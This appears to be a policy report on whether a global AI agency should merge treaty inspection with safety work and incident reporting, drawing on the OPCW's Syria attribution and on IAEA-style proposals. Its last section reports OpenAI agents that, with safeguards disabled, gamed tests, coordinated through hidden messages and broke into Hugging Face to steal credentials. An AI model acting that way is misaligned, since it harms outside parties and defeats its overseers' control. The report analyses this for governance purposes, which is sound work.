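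Russia objected that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was part of that power. Iran said the treaty gave the staff no right to assign blame. Opponents wanted members to amend the treaty first, while supporters argued that overseeing compliance was already the members' job. China, India and South Africa also voted against, so the opposition extended beyond Syria and its closest allies.

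### What the new team found

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It reports what it has "reasonable grounds" to believe, and member states decide what to do. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, convict anyone of a crime or make a final ruling that a state has broken the treaty.

The OPCW investigation team's first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. A year later the team blamed the air force for dropping chlorine on Saraqib in 2018, as the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reported. The third report, in January 2023, held the air force responsible for the attack on Douma in April 2018. The fourth, in 2024, concerned an attack at Marea. The fifth (OPCW, 2026) concluded that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder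 near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name.

For the Kafr Zeita case, the team examined the remains of a cylinder that the fact-finding mission had received in April 2017, more than a year before members voted for attribution. The 2018 decision covered attacks that the mission had already confirmed, so material collected without a mandate to assign blame became evidence for assigning it. This was good for justice in Syria, but a developer deciding whether to send incident reports to an AI safety body would have to consider that a later majority might open the files to enforcers. Separation alone would not remove this risk, because members can change a separate body's rules too. A promise to keep reports from enforcers would help more, if it covered past reports and members could not easily repeal it.

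Syria denied everything and kept the team out. The Trench, a specialist website on chemical and biological weapons, pointed out that Syria could no longer comply fully without admitting it had lied. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. No member had received that penalty before. Syria still attended meetings and circulated complaints.

Syria began cooperating only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. A member of the OPCW's investigation team entered the country for the first time in February 2025, with the Director-General's delegation, the OPCW (2026) reported. The new government then gave the investigators full access and documents for the Kafr Zeita case. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, according to DW. Syria was willing to destroy stockpiles that the old government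 had hidden, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

### Consensus, budgets and Russia's seat

The OPCW's Council had usually agreed the budget by consensus, but in October 2018 states that opposed attribution also opposed funding it. The Council voted 27 to 5 in favour of the budget, with eight abstentions, which was not enough because abstentions carry more weight there. The full membership passed the budget the next month, after Russia and Iran had forced votes on three amendments. A conference to review the treaty then ended without an agreed document. Sanders-Zakre (2018) called that outcome a negative signal in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, but considered the funding for attribution a notable gain.

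The following table uses figures from McLeish, the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) and *Two Years On, Syria’s Suspension from the OPCW Was Beneficial* (2023) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). FDD is an American think tank that wants the OPCW to suspend Russia as well.

| Budget for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
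| 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 |
| 2021 | 103 | 14 | 13 |
| 2022–23 | 102 | 12 | 18 |
| 2023 (revised) | 99 | 7 | 15 |
| 2026–27 | Adopted by consensus; Russia dissociated itself | | |

The budget survived and open opposition to it shrank, but other disputes continued. In November 2025, China, Iran and Russia dissociated themselves from the OPCW's annual report, meaning they let it pass but recorded their disagreement. A working group on the rules for electing the Council could not agree on any recommendation.

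Russia keeps losing those elections. In November 2025 Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine beat it to the three seats for Eastern Europe. A year later it received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, its fourth defeat in a row, according to UNN. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats, Теляшев reported. The defeats probably have more to do with Russia's invasion of Ukraine than with the attribution power it had opposed in 2018, because Russia was still on the Council in May 2022, nearly four years after the vote on that power.

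Russia still seeks the OPCW's help while rejecting its judgments, as it did with ICAO when it appealed over Ukrainian drones. In November 2026 Tarabrin hoped that OPCW experts would visit Russia in 2027 to examine its claims that Ukraine had used toxic chemicals, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). A Russian official said the country had sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years.

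Technical assistance seems to have suffered least. The OPCW (2025) report on cooperation for the year to August 2025 covers fellowships, research grants and an assessment of its chemical safety and security programme. Russia, China and Iran all spoke in the November 2025 debate on this work, and the conference's record mentions no country dissociating itself from the outcome. But this reveals little about candour, as with the survival of the IAEA's aid programme.

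### Did attribution politicise the OPCW?

China and Russia say that it did. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Daxue, a Chinese diplomat, argued in 2025 that politicisation and division were undermining the tradition of consensus, and that members now called votes too readily. The timing supports part of this argument, because the dispute over attribution led directly to the vote on the 2019 budget. *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference* (2020), a legal analysis, also acknowledged that the decision had caused major political divisions. In 2019 the new team relied on €1.3 million in voluntary contributions, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, which made it easier for critics to portray the team as the donors' project.

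Western governments and FDD blame the bad relations on the attacks themselves and on Russia's protection of the attacker. They can point out that relations were bad before the vote. On 13 April 2018, for example, Dutch intelligence stopped Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from nearby. FDD also says Syria's suspension made the organisation work more smoothly, because Russia no longer obstructed business so often to protect its ally.

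Votes against the OPCW's budget fell from 27 to 7 as the attribution team published more findings. If attribution itself were harming the organization, we would expect opposition to have grown. Some of the decline has other causes, because the war in Ukraine isolated Russia, Western diplomats lobbied African states, and Russia forced fewer votes. But Syria's return also suggests that attribution wasn't doing the harm. A government that had nothing to gain from denying the attacks let the investigators in, and members restored Syria's rights by consensus while the team was still working.

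The second explanation fits the evidence better, though the first is right about how members make decisions. States that could not stop attribution at the OPCW began to fight over its whole budget, including the parts they liked. The OPCW survived this retaliation because the opponents were a minority and Russia was not indispensable to the assistance programme. A combined AI agency would risk the same retaliation, and neither condition would be assured if the leading developers were all in two or three countries.

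The dispute also affected the separate mechanism. It depended on the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, and it ended. The combined body could continue because most of its members wanted it to.

### What separation costs

After the joint mechanism lapsed, the fact-finding mission was still confirming chemical attacks in Syria, but no international body could say who had carried them out. Two AI bodies could leave a similar gap if the safety body could report that a model had escaped its containment but not that a government had ordered the test, and the security body had no authority to act without a formal complaint.

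Handing a case from one team to another can also be slow. The fact-finding mission reported on the Kafr Zeita attack in January 2022, more than five years after it happened, and the attribution team did not name the air force as responsible until January 2026. War and Syria's refusal to cooperate caused much of the delay, and both teams belonged to the same organisation. But a warning that took this long to pass through two investigations would be useless to another AI developer running a similar model.

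Part of the reason is that independent investigators repeat work. The attribution team held its own interviews, ordered further analyses of 12 samples and chose outside experts who had not worked on the incident before, which made its findings more credible. But the team could get the cylinder and the mission's files from its own organisation. A separate body would have needed an agreement, and possibly the consent of the states that had supplied them.

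Separate bodies may also lose expertise, as the Federal Reserve's defenders feared. The loss would be more serious in AI than in banking, because few people outside the leading companies understand the most capable models well enough to inspect them or repair their safeguards. Two agencies would compete to hire the same people, and a poorer country might struggle to find enough engineers to respond to both.

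Two bodies with access to the same company can also miss the same problem. Before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, neither the New York branch of the Federal Reserve nor the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, stopped the bank from using accounting tricks to hide its debts. A congressman cited this failure as an argument against letting the Federal Reserve supervise banks. The failure is at least as good an argument for deciding, before an accident, which body must act on problems that both can see.

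## Who argues for one AI agency, and who for several?

The people who have proposed international bodies for AI mostly wanted to persuade states to join, share out scarce experts and avoid an institution that would soon be out of date, rather than to encourage candour. Their reasons still bear on whether inspectors and safety engineers should work for the same organisation.

### One agency, backed by chips

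Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and inspect states and companies for compliance. It would also promote research and share access to the technology. Like the IAEA, the agency would have a dual mandate to spread the benefits of frontier AI and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody develops or deploys it unsafely.

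The main incentive to join would come from a second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that lost its supply could regain it by complying. Belfield expects this to be persuasive because countries cannot usefully stockpile chips that will be outdated within a few years or even months.

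The sellers are also few enough to act together. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Inspections would come last. National AI institutes would first test models and compare methods, and governments would turn the results into shared standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised, and later monitor chips remotely. Finally, inspectors would visit data centres, perhaps to check a random sample of chips for tampering. Belfield is cautious about visits partly because American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

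Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have objected that states disagree about the danger, that software is intangible and that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model takes huge, visible sites even if the finished model is only a file. Belfield also replies that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful, but this is harder to accept. The agency's inspectors built a respected system for checking declared nuclear material, but they uncovered few of the secret weapons programmes.

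### Would the incentive help safety work?

Access to chips could persuade a country to accept inspectors, but it is a poor reward for taking part in safety research. Everyone gains if a developer in any country learns how to prevent a containment failure, so keeping that knowledge from non-members could harm the members too. Ho and colleagues suggested publishing safety findings and rewarding members with cheaper access to other, commercially valuable inventions.

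The threat of losing chips could also make countries less candid by raising the penalty that a report may bring (C in the reporting rule). Suppose a country values help from safety engineers at 10 and its chip supply at 1,000 (both numbers are invented). If silence carries no risk, the country will report an incident only if the chance of losing its chips as a result is below 1%. With a penalty of 100, the limit was 10%.

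Moving safety work to a separate body would not solve this problem if chip exporters could read its reports. Exporters could stop selling to a country because of a serious incident there, just as Saudi Arabia checked pilgrims more closely because of meningitis reports. Excluding incident reports from the evidence for certification would help more, and Belfield's plan could include such a rule. The agency could certify a country based on its laws, chip records and inspection results.

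Belfield also discusses a milder alternative, the International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Like ICAO, it would certify countries' regulation, whereas Belfield's agency, like the IAEA, would monitor individual companies and data centres. Belfield regards the two as points on a spectrum. The difference matters a good deal for candour, because an auditor of regulators can do much of its job without reading a developer's account of its own mistakes. But the auditor would be less likely to catch a government helping a developer cheat.

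The incentive argument therefore supports having one agency handle standards and inspections and offer some benefits. It is a much weaker argument for having the same agency receive incident reports or run joint safety research.

### Four bodies, with assistance beside inspection

Ho and colleagues sorted their eight functions into four possible bodies. The following table compares their scheme with Belfield's.

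| Task | Belfield | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | International AI Agency | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | International AI Agency | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control chips and other inputs | Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Conduct safety research | International AI Agency and national institutes | AI Safety Project |
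| Spread access to AI | International AI Agency | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Assess the evidence | Summits and expert reports | Commission on Frontier AI |

This plan only partly separates safety from security, because the Governance Organization would also help countries apply its standards, which is part of the safety mission. An engineer sent to improve a country's testing would work for the same body that might later find the country in breach.

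They separate safety research for different reasons. The Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, with its own computing power and leading researchers. It would need deep access to advanced models, which developers might refuse because a visitor could copy a model, train an imitation on its answers or learn how to build another. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew these difficulties well, but their employers also had an interest in who got access.

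Ho and colleagues did consider some mergers. They wrote that the Commission and the Safety Project would make "an obvious pairing", and that the Collaborative could grow into a leading centre for safety research. They did not suggest merging the Safety Project with the body that monitors compliance, but this only mildly supports separation, since they did not claim that their grouping was the best one. Their eight functions also do not include collecting incident reports, so they left open which body should handle this most sensitive part of the safety mission.

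In two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, researchers also expected several institutions. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued in 2024 that AI governance would probably become a "regime complex", a loose set of bodies with overlapping tasks. This was partly a forecast, because governments had already begun to deal with AI in many places and were unlikely to hand it all to one agency. In the other paper, Hadrien Pouget and colleagues wanted to protect scientific assessments of AI's risks from political negotiation.

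Ho and colleagues similarly wanted a clear buffer between experts and policymakers. This would help the safety mission, but it separates science from politics rather than safety from security. An inspectorate needs a buffer just as much, because its findings are worth little if governments can edit them. Even independent scientists can lack the data they need, as the WHO's advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 found.

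### Which general trade-offs matter here

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, climate and other agreements to examine whether one institution should oversee a range of AI issues. Their question is broader than whether security and safety should have separate bodies, so some of their considerations matter more here than others.

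The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules matters most. Stricter agreements tend to attract fewer countries, so an agreement meant to include every country has to demand less. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Paris Agreement on climate change, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A combined AI agency would face this choice for security and safety at once. If it insisted on inspections, a country that refused them would also miss the warnings about accidents.

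Separate bodies could have different members. Almost every country could join the safety body, and those willing to accept inspectors could join the security body. Governments have already tried something similar at the AI summits, where, according to Belfield, a larger track included China and a smaller one concentrated on American allies. Neither track involved inspections, so the precedent is limited, but it shows that rivals will discuss safety in a forum where they have few obligations.

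The drawback of that flexibility is what Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping, in which states choose the institution that suits them. A leading AI power could join the safety body and point to its good work there without ever accepting inspectors. Powerful states are best at this. When developing countries tried to address intellectual property at the UN's trade and development body, richer countries moved the subject to another organisation and eventually to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

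A combined agency would require fewer resources. Separate bodies compete for the same scarce experts and hold separate meetings, which small countries and campaign groups struggle to attend. A poor country might send one official to a combined agency, but if there were two bodies, it might send nobody to the second.

The risk of failure is an argument for several agencies. A central institution puts many issues "in a single basket", so its collapse would do more damage, and the public failure of a flagship AI agency could discredit later attempts. Opponents of attribution at the OPCW voted against its whole budget, which shows how such a failure might begin. Cihon and colleagues add that a single agency is easier to lobby, although powerful states and companies also have an advantage with many bodies because they can afford to attend them all.

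Slow treaty negotiations are a reason to start the safety work first. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 countries and took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. An inspection treaty for AI would probably be slow too, and a safety body that had to wait for it would miss years of accidents.

Political power matters less to this question, except in the case of the WTO, which is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. But where authority is divided, institutions can contradict each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Two AI bodies could similarly contradict each other if the safety body advised researchers to train a deceptive model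 to study it and the security body treated the model as a breach. A single agency could settle this internally, though two bodies could also agree on an exemption in advance.

Cihon and colleagues did not choose a side. They thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They also warned that the real obstacle may be rivalry between states, which no institutional design can remove.

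### Two draft agreements

Some campaigners and researchers have sketched whole agreements. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a treaty that would set up several bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee limits on AI development, a joint laboratory would conduct research, and a tribunal would judge disputes. The laboratory is meant to pool countries' expertise and resources to make AI safe.

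Another good reason to separate a laboratory from the people who enforce limits is that a laboratory that trains powerful models has to be inspected, and inspectors who report to the same head would be checking their colleagues. The IAEA rarely has this problem because it does not run power reactors.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition. One technical body would track chips, verify how countries used them and oversee restrictions on dangerous research. The draft relies heavily on verification because the researchers expect the parties to distrust each other.

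This is mainly a design for the security mission, but its restrictions on research make it hard to keep safety out of the body's work. Research into understanding a model can also help someone improve it, so the body would have to judge which safety projects to allow. Safety researchers would then need the enforcers' permission, even if somebody else paid for their work. ControlAI's plan creates a laboratory partly because it starts from the need to pool effort, while the institute's plan concentrates on control partly because it starts from the danger of cheating.

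### How AI changes the case

One argument for a single agency is that both missions would deal with the same few companies, experts and data centres. Belfield expected frontier regulation to focus on five to ten of the largest companies, which would not want to supply the same information repeatedly or undergo several rounds of tests that gave the same evidence. The best reply is that two bodies with separate heads could still agree on common forms and share some test results.

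The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Ho and colleagues suggested researchers could hold posts at both a company and the Safety Project. An engineer could similarly work part-time for both AI bodies, but developers would reasonably wonder which employer would see her notes.

A single test can reveal both a hazard and a treaty breach. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can copy itself to an outside server. Every developer that uses similar methods needs to know. If a treaty bans models with that ability, the result is also evidence against the country that allowed it. One agency would need to run the test only once, but a developer that expected an accusation would have good reason to resist the test or make it less thorough.

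Supporters of separate bodies can answer that inspectors might not need such tests, because they could check chips while safety staff examined models. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the check reveals little that a safety engineer would want to keep confidential.

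This division works only as long as counting chips is a good way to find dangerous models. Belfield acknowledged that governments use computing power as a stand-in for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of computing for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, but better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less computing. A model that needed all the computing a treaty allows might therefore need much less a few years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit or start testing what models can do, and if they tested models, they would want the safety staff's results.

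A separate AI safety body would still face the fear of spying, and might face more of it than the inspectorate. An inspector who checks chips for tampering need not see the model, but an engineer who studies why it misbehaves may need to see its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an IAEA inspector cannot take a reactor away. This weakens the usual argument that rivalry between the leading states is a reason to keep inspectors away from safety work.

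It could reduce the fear by asking for less access. Ho and colleagues pointed out that researchers can develop many tests by sending a model questions, without access to its weights. Research on a model's internal workings needs the weights, but often not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Incident reports don't require visits. Cooperation between the United States and China could start with these, and add visits only if both sides came to trust the arrangement.

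Rivalry also affects who would join. Belfield thought an agency of American allies, without China, was more likely than a global one, because of general hostility, China's objections to chip export controls and American fears of Chinese espionage. A combined agency with that membership would leave one of the two leading AI powers out of its safety work. This is the strongest AI-specific reason to separate the missions. The best reply is that a safety body with both powers might achieve little while each was trying to overtake the other. But even a modest exchange of warnings would be better than none.

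### Where officials stand in late 2026

Prominent figures have supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA for years. Belfield lists the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres among those who raised the idea in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for such a body at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi (Калак 2026, *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”*). His support is notable because the agency would inspect his company, although an international agency might also suit a large developer better than many different national rules.

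Guterres's latest proposal is less specific about institutions. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries in carrying these out, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

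Most of that list belongs to the safety mission. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres also said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to verify risks and that the companies building AI must be held to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Companies might hesitate to describe their near misses to a body that holds them to account. Negotiators who take up his call will have to decide whether the same body should collect these reports and hold companies to account.

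Other speakers in Barbados were more interested in leverage over companies. The country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments to buy a model only if they could cut it off in an emergency. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Like Belfield's chip agreement, these proposals leave the penalty to governments and buyers, so they would work with one agency, two or none.

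Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and governments had not chosen a successor when he spoke. Hickok and colleagues reported that the race began in April with four candidates, and Теляшев reported that it had seven by early October. An unnamed source said Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, had received the most support in the Security Council's fourth informal vote.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is also a candidate and has the most direct experience of managing inspectors and safety engineers together. He promised to act independently and follow the UN Charter if appointed, but that doesn't show whether he would recommend the IAEA's structure for AI. Supporters of one agency could cite his staff's work on both inspection and safety at Zaporizhzhia, while supporters of separate bodies could cite Iranian politicians' accusations that he was spying.

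Whichever side wins the argument, only governments can create an international agency. The United States and China are still competing for the lead in AI, and in September President Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. A government that prefers voluntary commitments at home is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors soon. It might accept an exchange of safety information, so an international body for safety may well come first. Governments would then have to decide whether to add inspectors to it.

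## Could one agency keep the two missions apart inside?

If governments add inspectors to an AI safety body, they could try to protect its incident reports with a firewall, a rule or structure that stops information, staff or money from passing between the two missions. Parts of such a firewall already exist elsewhere. The IAEA keeps its inspectors and safety engineers in separate departments, and American pilots send their reports to NASA instead of their regulator. Separation would be difficult in AI because inspectors and engineers would often want the same file.

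### What a firewall is made of

An agency with both missions would need at least separate departments, so that safety engineers' notes stay off the inspectors' computers and the same officials don't both advise a developer and question it. This separation leads to repeated work and missed leads, since an engineer who notices something odd in a data centre's logs can't tell the inspectors. It is hardest to maintain for the head of the agency, who can't forget a frank account of a failed safeguard when the inspectors ask which country to visit next. The head could agree to see only summaries without names, but would then be answerable for a programme that nobody in charge could fully examine.

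Separate boards would help keep the agency from going easy on violators, because the board that approves findings against them would not be the one that depends on their help with safety. But the agency would no longer be fully combined, since its two halves would share little more than a head. It would also need more meetings, and the boards might quarrel over shared decisions, such as choosing the next head. Many governments would send the same ambassador to both boards, which would weaken the separation.

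Separate budgets would have helped the OPCW, where opponents of attribution voted against the whole budget because there was only one to vote on. If an AI agency had two, a state could refuse to pay for inspectors without cutting off the office that handles incident reports. This would protect the safety mission but make the inspectors' funding easier to vote down, because it would no longer be in the same budget as a popular programme. The separation can also fail if both halves use the same building, computers and lawyers, because somebody has to divide the bill, and an agency head who is short of inspectors can charge more of it to the safety side.

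People also carry information with them. An engineer who spends two years reading incident reports and then becomes an inspector will know which developers had trouble with containment, even if she takes no files. The agency could require a waiting period between the two jobs. A fairly short one might be enough in AI, because her knowledge of particular models would soon be out of date, but it would make it harder to hire people who are already scarce. It also wouldn't stop officials from passing information to their own governments, which is the leak a rival government would fear most. Many international officials are on loan from their governments, and when they go home, an intelligence service may ask what they saw.

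Protected incident reports matter most for candour. Weak protection bars inspectors from using a report as evidence, while strong protection also bars them from using it to decide where to look. A developer would want strong protection, because inspectors who know which server to examine can usually find other evidence.

Strong protection for what someone discloses can ruin a good case against them, as in the American prosecution of Oliver North, a former White House official. In 1987 North testified to Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, under an order that barred prosecutors from using the testimony directly or indirectly. The prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided the televised hearings. A jury convicted North in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside a year later because the trial judge had not ruled out that his testimony had influenced the witnesses.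 Whenever a state complained that a case against it had begun with the state's own report, an AI inspectorate would similarly have to prove that it had not.

An outside auditor could help prove that the two missions are kept apart by checking who had opened which files and asking inspectors where each lead came from. This would deter deliberate misuse, but it could miss information passed on in conversation, which leaves no record. Much would depend on the auditor's terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms on which they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

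OpenAI chose the period the outside reviewers would study and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how good its own investigation was. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, although they could state whether they thought anything important was missing. The reviewers had planned to spend two days at the company, but it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the extra data led them to revise the report substantially. This was generous of a company under no obligation, but an auditor checking the firewall between an agency's two missions would need to choose its own questions and return without an invitation.

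### What may pass through the firewall?

The hardest part to design is the rule for what information may pass between the two missions. If none may pass, the agency can know of a serious breach and be unable to act on it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long faced this problem. Its delegates visit prisoners and raise abuses with the detaining government in private. It criticises a government publicly only if the violations are major and repeated, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims. Governments that would never admit a prosecutor let the ICRC in on these terms. But silence can have terrible consequences. In October 1942 the ICRC's governing committee had information that the Nazis were murdering deported Jews, but decided not to publish a draft appeal about the treatment of civilians. The ICRC's leaders have since called its conduct during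 the Holocaust the greatest failure in its history.

If the agency is free to pass every report to enforcers, its members will stop reporting. Suppose, as in the invented example earlier, that help is worth 10, the penalty is 100 and staying silent carries no risk. If six in ten of the reports that reached enforcers led to a penalty, members would do better to stay silent once the agency passed on more than one report in six.

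Members could agree in advance on a fixed list of grave breaches that safety staff must report to security staff. Developers could then tell whether a report would stay private, and safety staff would have no discretion for a powerful country to exploit. But whoever writes the list has to foresee the incidents. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state, but the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought the governor should have accepted an earlier, broader bill. California's threshold applies to reports from companies to the state, not between offices, but anyone drafting the agency's list would face the same problem.

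A scale of severity might stay useful longer than a list of named acts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels for loss of control, from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep a system in check. Members could agree to pass on everything above a certain level, but somebody would still have to judge the level before the facts were clear. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a cybersecurity issue, and concluded only later that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

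Any list or scale also discourages governments from reporting the incidents it covers. A government that has committed a listed breach will keep quiet if it can, so the agency gains little from being allowed to pass such reports on. The list is useful mainly when the government expects to be found out anyway, or needs help so urgently that it accepts the consequences.

An independent panel could instead decide case by case. It could weigh how serious the breach was, whether anyone was still in danger and whether inspectors could find the evidence without the report. It might pass on a summary and hold back the engineers' own words. But a developer can't predict what a panel will decide and will probably assume the worst. A panel would also need time to gather facts. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation of agents' misbehaviour could take weeks or months, though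 a narrower one could establish the basics sooner. A panel would have to decide on incomplete facts or wait while the evidence became harder to collect.

Letting safety staff pass a report to inspectors only with the reporter's consent protects candour best, and it still has some use for enforcement. A company that has suffered an intrusion may want inspectors to know, and a government may want the same if it has caught one of its own developers hiding something. But the rule doesn't help against a government that ordered the breach. The agency would also have to decide whose consent counts, since an engineer may want to pass on a report that her employer would rather bury. And safety staff could never tell inspectors that they had asked for consent and not received it, because that would point to a suspect.

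The best rule is probably to let safety staff pass a report to inspectors without the reporter's consent only if it describes one of a short list of deliberate acts. The list might include hiding a model from inspectors or giving one to somebody the treaty bars from having it. Reports of accidents, even serious ones, would stay with the safety staff unless the reporter agreed otherwise. A panel could settle the few borderline cases. A careless developer would escape punishment based on its own report, but inspectors could still discover the carelessness for themselves.

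The rule also matters less than it may seem, because safety staff can do a lot without telling the enforcers anything. They can warn other developers without naming the source and, like the ICRC, press a government in private to fix the problem.

### Bridges between separate bodies

Two separate bodies need a transfer rule as much as one agency does. They also need agreed ways of working together, because a warning can easily get lost between them.

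The most useful thing for the two missions to share would be a warning channel. The safety body would describe each hazard to all its members and to the inspectors without revealing where it arose, so inspectors would know what to look for but not whom to suspect. Because there are so few leading developers, inspectors could sometimes guess the source, and the safety body might have to leave out details that would have helped engineers. Inspectors should also warn engineers about dangerous flaws they find. They have little reason to withhold a warning, except that it might alert a suspect before the inspection is over.

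The bodies could also draw on one list of experts, much as the WHO lends technical help to the UN Secretary-General's investigations of suspected attacks. An expert might inspect one country and advise another, but not do both in the same country within, say, three years. This would let a small number of experts serve both bodies, but it would work badly if the leading developers were all in two or three countries, because each expert would soon run out of countries to work in.

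The two bodies would also have to agree on who goes in first after a serious incident, because engineers trying to stop the damage may destroy evidence. OpenAI seems to have done something like this innocently. On 4 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, its agents' activity caused an outage. The company then deleted the messages the agents had been leaving for one another, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

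AI engineers could go in before inspectors, as firefighters enter a burning building before detectives. Before the engineers changed anything, somebody would have to copy the logs and leave the copy, sealed, with a third party. Inspectors could open it only if they had grounds from another source. If a government refused to allow the copy, the engineers would have to choose between helping anyway and leaving the system out of control.

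### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is well enough documented to test these designs. According to its technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show their true abilities. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents exchanging messages joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

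The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

The order in which people learned of the problem matters more here than the technical details. The table below draws on Willison's timeline and three other accounts: Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, and Moon's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026).

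| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving messages for one another during training. Some take over Hugging Face users' accounts and probe the site, which the press reports only in September |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage at OpenAI, which fixes a flaw and reports it to the software's maker |
| 10–11 July | During a new round of tests, agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and attack the platform |
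| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have broken in. OpenAI asks whether the attack has affected OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms this publicly |
| By 29 July | OpenAI says that the agents also breached other services |

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

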